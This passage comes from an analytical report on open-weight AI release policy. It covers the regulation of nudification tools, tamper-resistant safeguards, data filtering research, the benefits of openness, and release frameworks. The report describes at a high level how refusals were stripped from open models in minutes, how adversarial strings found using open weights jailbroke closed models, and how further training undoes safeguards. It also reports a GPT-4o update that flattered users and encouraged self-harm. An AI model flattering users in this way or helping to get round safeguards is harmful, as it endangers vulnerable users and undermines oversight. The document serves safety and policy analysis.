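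Hugging Face has even more control over Spaces, because they run on its own computers and it could filter them much as a closed developer does. Bouchaud and Semenzin had an AI model review the code of popular Spaces, and it found output checks in only 3 percent and input checks in none. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked the company in a July letter how it reviewed such tools before they went public. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to make these images, so better enforcement looks feasible. Stricter rules will push some users to private forums, but casual users may not follow.

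App stores, payment companies and search engines can pressure businesses that sell undressing as a service. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to legally require app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars to look for these businesses among their customers. They also found that search engines still showed results from removed sites for 26 members of parliament, and they want search engines to drop every result from a website that the authorities have seized. The US and UK now require platforms to take down reported images within 48 hours. This limits an image's spread, but the victim usually has to find it first. None of these measures affects someone who uses a free model at home and shares the results privately.

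Criminal law can in principle apply to that person, but enforcement in any country depends on finding people who work offline. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill includes an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to generate child abuse images. This would let police act against an altered model before they find any images made with it, while leaving general image models legal. The EU is negotiating a similar offence. According to the IWF, no US federal law explicitly bans such models, and one US district court has held that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated abuse images, though not their production.

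The EU's ban on nudification tools, set out in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to generate such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A company or other professional user breaks it by using any system for this purpose, but the AI Act's duties for users do not apply to purely personal use by individuals. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

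For open-weight image models, much will depend on what counts as significant technical modification. If loading a downloaded adapter counts, the developer of the base model may escape responsibility for what people do with adapters. If it does not, the developer may need safeguards that survive on other people's computers. The regulation makes some allowance for this difficulty, since demands for corrections after misuse should take account of how a system was released, including open-source releases. But a licence that merely forbids such images will probably not be enough. The law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) expects a provider that relies on contract terms alone to struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate.

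Enforcement of the EU ban started slowly. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the first day, and that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities to enforce the AI Act. The European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta that day how they keep undressing apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

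## Can safeguards survive the publication of weights?

The EU's ban on nudification tools may force developers of open-weight image models to provide safeguards that still work on other people's computers, which few safeguards do. Most of the protection around a closed model depends on its host, which can also replace a faulty model for everyone. In April 2025, for example, outside testers found that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not have recalled.

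A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, as Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have done, but anyone who runs the model can leave the filter out. A company that hosts the model for others may well keep it, so the filter protects some users.

The refusals that a model learns in fine-tuning are part of its published weights, but anyone who has the weights can remove them. In May 2026 the Financial Times removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without special hardware. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), which carries the Financial Times' report, adds that the maker of one removal tool counted more than 3,500 models altered with it and 13 million downloads of them. Those are his own figures, and one person may download many models. Still, they suggest that people who want an unrestricted model seldom need to alter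 one themselves. Google told the Financial Times that the problem affects all open models.

Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may lose safeguards without noticing. Some open-weight models have weak refusals to begin with. When US and British government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

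### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place, which is why the knowledge is so easy to recover. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it by removing dangerous material from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough public test of this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from the full dataset, and others from versions without material related to biological weapons.

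The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which another AI model had compiled from 24,453 documents on risky biology. More than 90 percent of documents passed this stage and needed no further check. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then classified the rest as dangerous or ordinary biology. This second stage used about 0.83 percent as much computing as training the main model.

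O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For the first 500 billion tokens, they dropped every document the blocklist caught, about 8 percent. For the last 50 billion, the stricter version again dropped everything the blocklist caught, 9.4 percent of documents, while the milder version also used the second stage and dropped 5 percent.

To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The set was easy to game, because always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46 percent. The researchers therefore removed questions that models could answer without reading them, and also ran a harder version in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, but did about as well as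 the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Before any tampering, the two worked about equally well. Afterwards they differed:

| What the testers did | Filtered model | Circuit breaking on an unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
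| Trained it further on unrelated text | Still ignorant | Knowledge soon came back |
| Trained it further on risky biology | Held out for up to 10,000 steps | Gave way more than ten times sooner |
| Put a passage with the answer in the prompt | Answered well | Still failed to answer |
| Combined further training with such a passage | Answered well | Answered well |

Ten thousand steps, each one round of adjusting the weights, used about 305 million tokens. That is far more than earlier safeguards had withstood, but only about 1/1,800 of the text the models originally learned from. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more for very little money. They think the real obstacle may be finding good training material. The project that assembled their biology documents and questions spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests,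 and dangerous material should be harder to collect. Nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

The third row of the table shows a more basic weakness. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models could answer them when given the abstract. Many models now search the web, so a user may not need to find the right paper. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model fixed this, but only until someone trained the model further.

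How much this matters depends on what the model adds for someone who can already find the documents. O'Brien and colleagues argue that it adds little, because a person with the same search tool could read the answer directly. But a novice may not know what to search for or how to combine the results, and a model might know both. Human experts search their own subject better than outsiders do, so a model that knows no virology may also search the virology literature poorly. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. If this is true, filtering would keep much of its value even against users with web access.

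Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. It worked for specialised science, which a model can learn only from a small share of its training text. Other researchers who filtered out toxic or generally harmful text found that their models were sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request, and that it may need some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago similarly told the Financial Times that models trained on cleaned data might be too "naive" to notice malicious use.

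The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and weak even for their size, and multiple-choice questions are very different from laboratory work. The evidence from larger models is mixed. OpenAI filtered some dangerous material out of the training data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues found the filtering ineffective, and suggest that the details of a filter may matter a great deal. Outsiders can hardly tell which details matter, because developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how they chose it.

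### Releases with less hacking ability

In the autumn of 2026, three Chinese companies applied the same idea to cyberattacks, in models hundreds of times larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot provided the most useful measurement. It had found material on hacking and software flaws in the later stages of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, including in the tasks on which the model practised. The company removed this material but kept general programming, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

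On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, about a tenth lower than the 90.5 percent scored by a similar version without these measures. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that the new model still beat its predecessor, Kimi K3, which CAISI had already found better at building exploits than GLM-5.2. The release therefore gave attackers a better tool than K3, though a weaker one than they would have had without the measures.

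Two things likely explain why so much of the ability survived. Moonshot seems to have filtered only the later stages of training, so the model may have learned a good deal about hacking in the first months. General programming skill may also be enough for most of the test, since someone who understands how a program works can often see how to break it. If this is the main reason, a stricter filter would not help much unless it also made the model worse at programming. The scores also measure only the model as Moonshot released it, not how quickly further training would restore the missing tenth.

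Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This makes the best existing models the baseline, so the baseline rises with each stronger release.

Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November. The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that the company kept defensive material in the training data but filtered out exploit development, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). Defenders use the last two every day, so the filter probably makes the model less useful to them. The investigators at Hugging Face needed a model that could make sense of thousands of real attack commands. Tencent had also published the weights of an early version, *Hy4 Preview*. If that version contained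 more hacking knowledge, the later filter doesn't affect the copies people already have.

Alibaba followed on 16 November with Qwen4-Max. The company also removed offensive material from the training data and kept material that helps a model find and repair flaws, according to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026). Alibaba's own experts concluded that the model had become substantially better at defence and safer against offensive use, but the company's statement gives no figures for either. Unlike the other two companies, Alibaba kept its model closed, though The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in challenge to US rivals* reports that the company promised smaller versions of the series soon. Because the large model runs on Alibaba's own servers, the company does not have to rely on the removal of training data to prevent misuse.

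Safety may not be the only motive. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* notes that the releases came after China's Ministry of Commerce proposed to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. A company facing such a ban has a reason to advertise reduced abilities whether or not the reduction would survive tampering. The article also quotes Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, who calls the method a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

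### Making safeguards harder to undo

Anyone can undo any safeguard in the weights with enough further training. Research on tamper resistance therefore aims to make this so slow or expensive that few people bother. One approach is circuit breaking. Others train a finished model to lose particular knowledge, called unlearning, or teach it false information about dangerous procedures. O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching false information by adding invented biology to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the questions they were supposed to fail.

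The results depend heavily on who does the testing. People who invent a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred steps, and the more durable ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Stephen Casper and Kyle O'Brien led both this review and *Deep Ignorance*, so their more favourable view of filtering also needs confirmation from other groups.

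The field has no standard test for whether safeguards survive. Researchers measure attack strength in steps, tokens, computing power or effort, which makes results hard to compare. An attack may fail with one set of training examples and succeed with another. Most studies test only further training, although other changes to a model can also weaken its safeguards. Tests that examine only the weights miss a further problem that *K-Bench* (2026) demonstrates with private information. A model can pass a check that it has forgotten someone's details and still reveal them when it works as an agent with access to documents.

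Few developers publish such tests. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025. Six reports mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happens when someone deliberately alters the model. The other developers may have done more than they reported, but users and regulators have no way to know.

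The 16 open problems that Casper and colleagues list also include ways to keep some control over a model after its release. A developer could keep part of the model on its own server, but users would have to wait for the two parts to communicate, and an attacker might reconstruct the missing part. Encryption is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Hidden marks in the weights could help investigators trace a copy, but common alterations can make the marks undetectable.

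Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, think it is far too early to give up on tamper resistance and want developers to invest more in it. Casper and colleagues agree the work is worthwhile but see little incentive for companies to do it. Weak safeguards do not settle whether to publish. As Tse and colleagues note, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk.

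### What a developer can assume

A developer who publishes a model should assume that some users will run it without filters or refusals. The average user's skill is a poor guide to how soon this will happen, because one person can alter the model and share the result with everyone. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release. Similarly, if restoring filtered knowledge takes, say, $50,000 and a trained biologist, only the first group to do it needs either.

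Safeguards in the weights are still worth having. Refusals work for the many people who use a model without modifying it, including a teenager who asks a chatbot about self-harm. Filtering a narrow scientific field out of the training data probably delays attackers somewhat, and it keeps a model from giving dangerous details to someone who has not supplied them. But neither safeguard justifies a developer in assuming that the model lacks an ability. For hacking, the only measured reduction is about a tenth of a test score.

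Before publication, it therefore makes sense to assess the most dangerous version of the model that outsiders could plausibly make, with its refusals removed, further training in the risky subject, and access to search tools and documents. OpenAI did much of this for gpt-oss, though even such a test gives only a lower limit on how dangerous the model could become. If that version would be too dangerous to publish, the developer cannot rely on the official version's refusals to make the release safe.

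## What are the benefits, and can they be had without publishing weights?

If a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to publish, people lose the benefits that depend on having a copy of the weights. The developer can still provide the other benefits by giving people access to the model without publishing the weights.

### Research

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Anyone with the weights can read these probabilities and the intermediate numbers the network computes to produce them, whereas a closed service usually returns only text. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters with the example of medical diagnosis, where a researcher needs to know how confident a model is in its diagnosis. Asking the model is no substitute, because it has no direct access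 to its own probabilities.

Closed services cause two other problems for researchers. Hidden instructions, filters and web searches may affect an answer, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a result comes from the model itself. Providers also change their models. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60 percent between March and June 2023. Whether a researcher needs the weights depends on the aim:

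| Aim of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some AI system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Find a solution that people can check, such as a proof | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the provider keeps the version fixed | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if researchers can also separate the model from the system around it | Yes |
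| Explain a model's behaviour from its outputs | Only if the provider also gives more than text | Yes |
| Explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings | No | Sometimes |

Weights alone may not show how particular training texts affected a model. Finding out can require the training data, and often copies of the model saved during training, which only a few projects such as OLMo and Pythia publish. Other questions, such as how ChatGPT affects its users, are better studied on a closed model.

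Scientists often use open-weight models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 that used language models in the research itself. Among papers from 2026, 44.0 percent of those that relied on a single model family used an open-weight one, and 87.2 percent of those that used several families included at least one open-weight family.

These figures do not show that the researchers needed the weights, since many may have chosen a model for its price or how well it handles Chinese. The recent growth came from Chinese models, while use of Meta's Llama and Mistral's models fell between 2025 and 2026. Among papers that used only one family of models, 37.1 percent of those from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2 percent of those with no visible link to China, after adjustment for other differences between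 papers. Dunivin concludes that science as a whole is not turning towards openness.

Researchers outside China still depend on these models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, says in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to all of them would be a "big problem for doing research".

### Competition and lower prices

Any company with enough chips can host a published model and sell access to it. Hosts of the same model compete mainly on price, so none can charge much more than the computing costs. The developer of a closed model can add a larger margin.

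Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue compared open and closed models on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that open models in their study cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens between May and September 2025, about an eighth of the $1.86 for closed ones. Open models achieved 89.6 percent of closed models' performance on benchmarks and usually caught up within 13 weeks. Yet closed models still accounted for nearly 80 percent of the text processed and almost 96 percent of the revenue.

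Nagle and Yue calculated that users could cut their spending by more than 70 percent by switching whenever a better open model was available. They applied this to a world market of just over $35 billion:

0.7 × $35 billion ≈ $25 billion saved per year

The real saving would be smaller because the estimate leaves out the cost of switching, which can include rebuilding software designed around another model. OpenRouter also handles only about 1 percent of world spending, and its users are unusually willing to switch. Nagle is chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

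Use has since moved towards open models. On Vercel, another service that passes requests to many models, their share of text rose from 13 percent in April 2026 to more than half in August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz, puts the open-weight share on OpenRouter at 69.1 percent. Customers seem to use open models for large amounts of cheap work and keep paying for closed ones where quality matters more.

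Closed developers have also cut their prices. OpenAI cut the price of one of its leading models by 80 percent in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September. Open models may have contributed, but closed developers also compete with each other, and running a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. The price cuts alone don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

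Competition from open models could weaken if companies stop publishing weights. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term costs, so companies must be publishing mainly to gain a later advantage. A company that has gained this advantage has less reason to keep publishing. Alibaba's Qwen was the most used open-weight family in Dunivin's 2026 papers, and in November Alibaba kept its largest new Qwen model closed.

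### Privacy and local control

Running an open model locally keeps data in-house, but Nagle says some companies avoid open models because they wrongly believe that using one makes private data public. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers open models important for analysing sensitive data and for regulated work. There are no good measurements of how many leaks local use prevents. Customers lose the privacy benefit when they use an open-weight model through an online host, as people do on OpenRouter, because the host receives their prompts.

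Having a copy of the weights also protects customers if a provider has to shut down its service. In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A customer with downloaded weights could have kept working. A closed provider can promise to delete customers' data, but it can't promise that a government will let it keep operating.

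### Neglected languages and uses

A developer may ignore a language or profession because there is little money in it, but people can adapt a published model themselves, as the team in Taiwan did. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) mentions EleutherAI and BigScience, two open research groups, with members on at least four continents, that worked on tools for speakers of less dominant languages.

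Weights also help people test how well a model handles their language. According to Michaelov and colleagues, the most reliable test of grammar is whether the model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than a slightly altered, incorrect one. Most closed services do not provide these probabilities.

The evidence for this benefit comes mainly from individual projects. Adapting a model is harder if it was trained on very little text in a language, because speakers of that language may need to collect much more and pay for a lot of training. A closed developer that sells fine-tuning could serve some of these speakers if it supports their language at a price they can afford.

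### Less concentrated power

People who argue that openness "democratizes" AI may mean that it gives more people influence over AI development, the ability to use AI, a share of the profits, or a say in how society governs it. Seger and colleagues distinguish these meanings and find that publishing weights does most to democratize development, because outsiders can change the model, and least to democratize governance, because the public gets no vote on what companies build or release.

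Publication can even strengthen the original developer, which can copy outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire engineers who already know its models. Training a leading model also remains too expensive for most groups. Among the 2026 papers Dunivin studied that used a single model family, Qwen accounted for half of all open-weight choices, so open weights can shift dependence from a few American companies to a Chinese one. But people who depend on downloaded weights are better off than customers of a closed service, because they can keep their version and change it as they like.

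### The case for structured access

Seger and colleagues thought that publishing models had done more good than harm up to 2023. They expected that some more capable models would soon be too dangerous to publish, at least until society had better defences. They did not claim that any existing model had reached that point.

They feared that criminals and governments would use such models for propaganda, surveillance, fraud, cyberattacks and weapons. Many people can run a leading model, though few can afford to train one. They estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost at least $1.7 million to train and that answering a 750-word prompt with it cost at most 6 cents.

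Published weights can also make closed models less safe. Researchers used the weights of Llama 2 and another open model, Vicuna, to find strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The same method worked against GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard.

Seger and colleagues also doubted that openness would protect AI as it often protects ordinary software. Once someone finds a flaw in a program, its developers can usually fix it completely and send out the fix automatically. A flaw in an AI model is harder to find, and developers can often fix it only partly. Users may also refuse a safety update because it removes something the model could do. Seger and colleagues therefore tentatively concluded that publishing AI models favours attackers more than publishing software does.

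They identified three main benefits of publication and suggested other ways to pursue each:

| Benefit | Where publication helps most | Suggested substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks on models | Complex safety problems, including those that appear only after fine-tuning | Independent auditors, staged release, rewards for reporting faults |
| Faster progress | New applications, more than safety research or leading models' abilities | Extensions that the developer reviews, downloads for vetted groups, special access for researchers |
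| Wider control over AI | Development, much more than governance | Citizens' assemblies, democratically chosen boards, regulation |

Several of these substitutes are forms of structured access, in which selected people use or study a model under set terms. An ordinary API is often enough to test a model's answers. For deeper work, Seger and colleagues favoured a research API, which would let approved researchers fine-tune a model more freely and perhaps examine its internal workings while the weights stay with the developer. They also accepted downloads for vetted groups, with a hidden mark in each copy to trace leaks. They wanted risk assessments to cover altered versions of a model, and they wanted governments to enforce safety rules where the stakes were high.

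By March 2026, little of this deeper access existed for closed models. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that let researchers see a closed model's internal states or guaranteed lasting access to exact versions. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a similar project in Europe already let researchers examine the internal states of open-weight models running on other people's computers. Closed developers could probably offer something similar, but they may not want outsiders to learn so much about their products.

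Structured access also lets whoever controls it turn researchers away. Seger and colleagues worried that developers would choose friendly auditors and favour researchers who served their commercial interests. Even approved researchers might have only "independence by permissions", meaning they could reach their own conclusions but only on questions their access let them study. Seger and colleagues suggested that a body representing several interests could decide who gets access. This would reduce favouritism, but a researcher it rejected would have no other way to get access, whereas anyone can download a published model without applying. An application process may also be too slow in an emergency, such as the intrusion at Hugging Face, where closed models blocked the investigators' requests.

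AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects more generally that precautionary rules suit closed developers, who can control how people use their models. It argues that governments should restrict models only as a last resort and on confident evidence. That standard is too strict for severe harms, because the evidence may arrive only after a release that nobody can reverse. But the substitutes for publishing weights need evidence too, because a research API that nobody has built does not make up for the research lost when a developer withholds the weights.

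If developers built such services, structured access could replace much of what weights offer for safety research and outside checks. But it could not give a hospital a model that works without a provider, or let hosts compete to run the same model. Many customers do not need the most capable model for those benefits. A bank that sorts letters on its own computers, for example, can use an older or smaller one. Withholding only the most dangerous models would therefore preserve most of the gains in privacy and price.

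### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 led US officials to consider restricting Chinese models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, published a letter opposing restrictions on open-weight models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed and would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed within days, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories (Microsoft, 2026).

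The signatories argued that open weights widen access, increase competition and let customers control their data. They accepted that developers lose control of published weights, but wrote that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights". They argued that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers, and that many outside researchers can find flaws and develop safeguards. They also warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

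Dario Amodei, replying for Anthropic on 27 July, denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that a ban on US businesses using Chinese models would not stop criminals, because they are rarely legitimate US businesses, or stop an authoritarian government from training a model in secret. He proposed stricter controls on chips, action against companies that train models on rivals' outputs on an industrial scale, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

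Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic earns nearly all its revenue from its AI tools, and Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accuse Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* explains that Nvidia, which sells the chips that run models, can offer cheap open models to increase demand for its chips. Nvidia would also lose customers under the chip controls Amodei proposed. Google and Amazon can earn money from hosting open models, but they also own shares in Anthropic and resell its models. Signing the letter went partly against OpenAI's interests as a seller of closed models, but the letter was general and committed it to very little.

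The two sides agree about an outright ban but disagree about what a developer should have to do before publishing. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but nobody can recall a published model once it has been shown to cause harm, so Amodei is right that testing has to come before publication.

Amodei would treat open and closed models equally, but in practice this may restrict open models more. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can add filters and monitor users, but the developer of an open-weight model may have to withhold the weights. Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails. If nobody may release it, mandatory testing could amount to a ban on the most capable open-weight models.

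The letter's comparison with open-source software is also weaker than it looks. Outside researchers can find flaws in a published model and may help improve the next one, but they cannot fix copies whose owners do not want them fixed. Anthropic's three weeks offline suggest that the argument about single points of failure is stronger.

Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders, especially in biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. Suppose, hypothetically, that a vaccine takes two months to design and another 22 to test, make and distribute. A model that made the design instant would shorten the response by only about 8 percent. Vaccinating a country takes longer than patching software, which a company can do on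 millions of computers in a day.

The attacker must also do physical work, and the argument depends on how much of that work a model can make easier. AI gave the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial no clear advantage. The quick attack Amodei describes is therefore still a forecast, although the trial does not refute a warning about later models and more skilled attackers.

Amodei wants testing before release to settle the matter. Such tests measure how much a model helps an attacker, but his comparison also includes how quickly a country can produce and distribute a vaccine, which they don't measure.

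Even if Amodei is right about biology, his argument does not apply equally to all of a model's knowledge. A developer could try to remove dangerous biology from the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and test whether the knowledge stays out. A model without that knowledge could still translate a neglected language or process a bank's letters.

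## How do the proposed frameworks decide whether to publish?

Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing does not specify how a developer should act on the results. Since 2023, researchers and developers have proposed several ways to use evidence to decide whether to publish a model's weights.

In its 2023 study *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, assessed how six kinds of risk change across seven levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. It concluded that malicious use becomes more likely as access widens, while the risk of reinforcing social bias rises and falls. A developer cannot decide whether to publish a particular model from the level of access alone, because the danger also depends on what the model can do. For example, publishing a model that can barely hold a conversation is safer than hosting one that explains how to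 make a virus.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, advise in their 2025 risk-management profile for general-purpose AI that developers planning to publish weights should first release the model in a more controlled way, such as through an API, and go further only if no substantial harm has emerged after a sufficient time. This lets the developer find some problems while it can still correct them. But a hosted model has filters and logs, so a trial without substantial harm is weak evidence about what people would do with altered copies. The developer also decides how much time is sufficient.

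### Four dimensions and three zones

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 is more detailed. Tse and colleagues limit it to open-weight models that come close to the best available models in some dangerous field, which leaves most open-weight models alone. They build on an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which sets red lines and yellow lines. A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that precautions need strengthening. Much of the earlier framework assumes that the developer still controls the model, so Tse and colleagues adapt it for models that nobody can take back. They ask developers to consider four things:

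- Deployment environment: where and how people will run the model. A company can apply the same rules to every customer of its API, but a published model may end up in a hospital or on a home computer, in countries with very different laws.
- Threat source: who or what could cause harm, including careless users and faults in the model itself. Tse and colleagues sort potential users into ordinary people who depend on ready-made tools, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and groups with as much money and computing power as an AI company.
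- Enabling capability: what the model can do that an attack depends on, above all any ability without which the attack would fail. The developer should judge this by what a well-resourced group could get out of the model through fine-tuning.
- Societal resilience: how well society can withstand the harm and recover, which depends on such things as secure software and checks by companies that sell DNA.

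The deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability together determine the danger of a release. A model crosses the threshold when that danger exceeds what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish in 2026 but acceptable in 2028, if hospitals and power companies had replaced their most vulnerable equipment by then.

There is no formula for deciding whether to publish. Tse and colleagues want one overall judgement, not a separate test for each dimension. That makes sense, because a dangerous ability matters less if few people can run the model, and more if society has no defence against it. But two honest assessors could easily disagree, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

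Tse and colleagues are more definite that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. For instance, if outsiders could raise a model's success rate in simulated attacks by ten percentage points through further training, the limit for publishing it should be at least ten points below the limit for hosting it. They don't say how large the difference should be in practice, but they cite evidence that removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous abilities more as models get larger, so a fixed difference would probably become too small.

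The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from altered versions | Publish the weights, with documentation and whatever monitoring is possible |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the sites that host the model take precautions | Restrict the release or stage it |
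| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and assess the model again |

Publication makes the most difference in the yellow zone, because customer identity checks and request filters do not work on a downloaded copy. Tse and colleagues instead suggest widening access in stages, admitting only vetted researchers, or offering an API while the company keeps assessing the weights. If a model turns out to be in the red zone after publication, they can only suggest that hosting sites and defenders try to limit the damage.

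How much testing a model needs depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that matches them needs standard evaluations, and one well below them needs only a simplified check. The developer should test again after any material change to the model's training, its tools or how it is released, so a company that has tested a model for its API cannot simply reuse the results when it wants to publish the weights.

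### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing between release channels. Z.ai gave security partners access first and published the weights last, citing the model's potential for both helpful and harmful use. It did this before the framework appeared, so the case is an illustration of the method, not a test of it.

The account also comes from Z.ai itself. It omits what the security partners found and what results would have led the company to withhold the weights. A staged release protects people only if a bad result at one stage can stop the next, and nobody outside Z.ai can tell whether that was possible here.

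The two weeks between the announcement and the publication of the weights gave software companies little time to fix flaws and get the fixes to their customers. A longer delay might have let more defenders prepare, but that does not make the release a mistake, since defenders gained the same model as attackers.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but now requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing it, so a model approved for the website or API does not automatically qualify for download. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's reasoning that the question is usually through which channel and on what conditions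 to release a model, rather than whether to release it. Tse and colleagues say the same in almost identical words.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation (such as deceiving people on a large scale), and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares its new model with the strongest open-weight model of the day and with the leading closed models available through an API. The result determines the model's level in that area:

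| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without service filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
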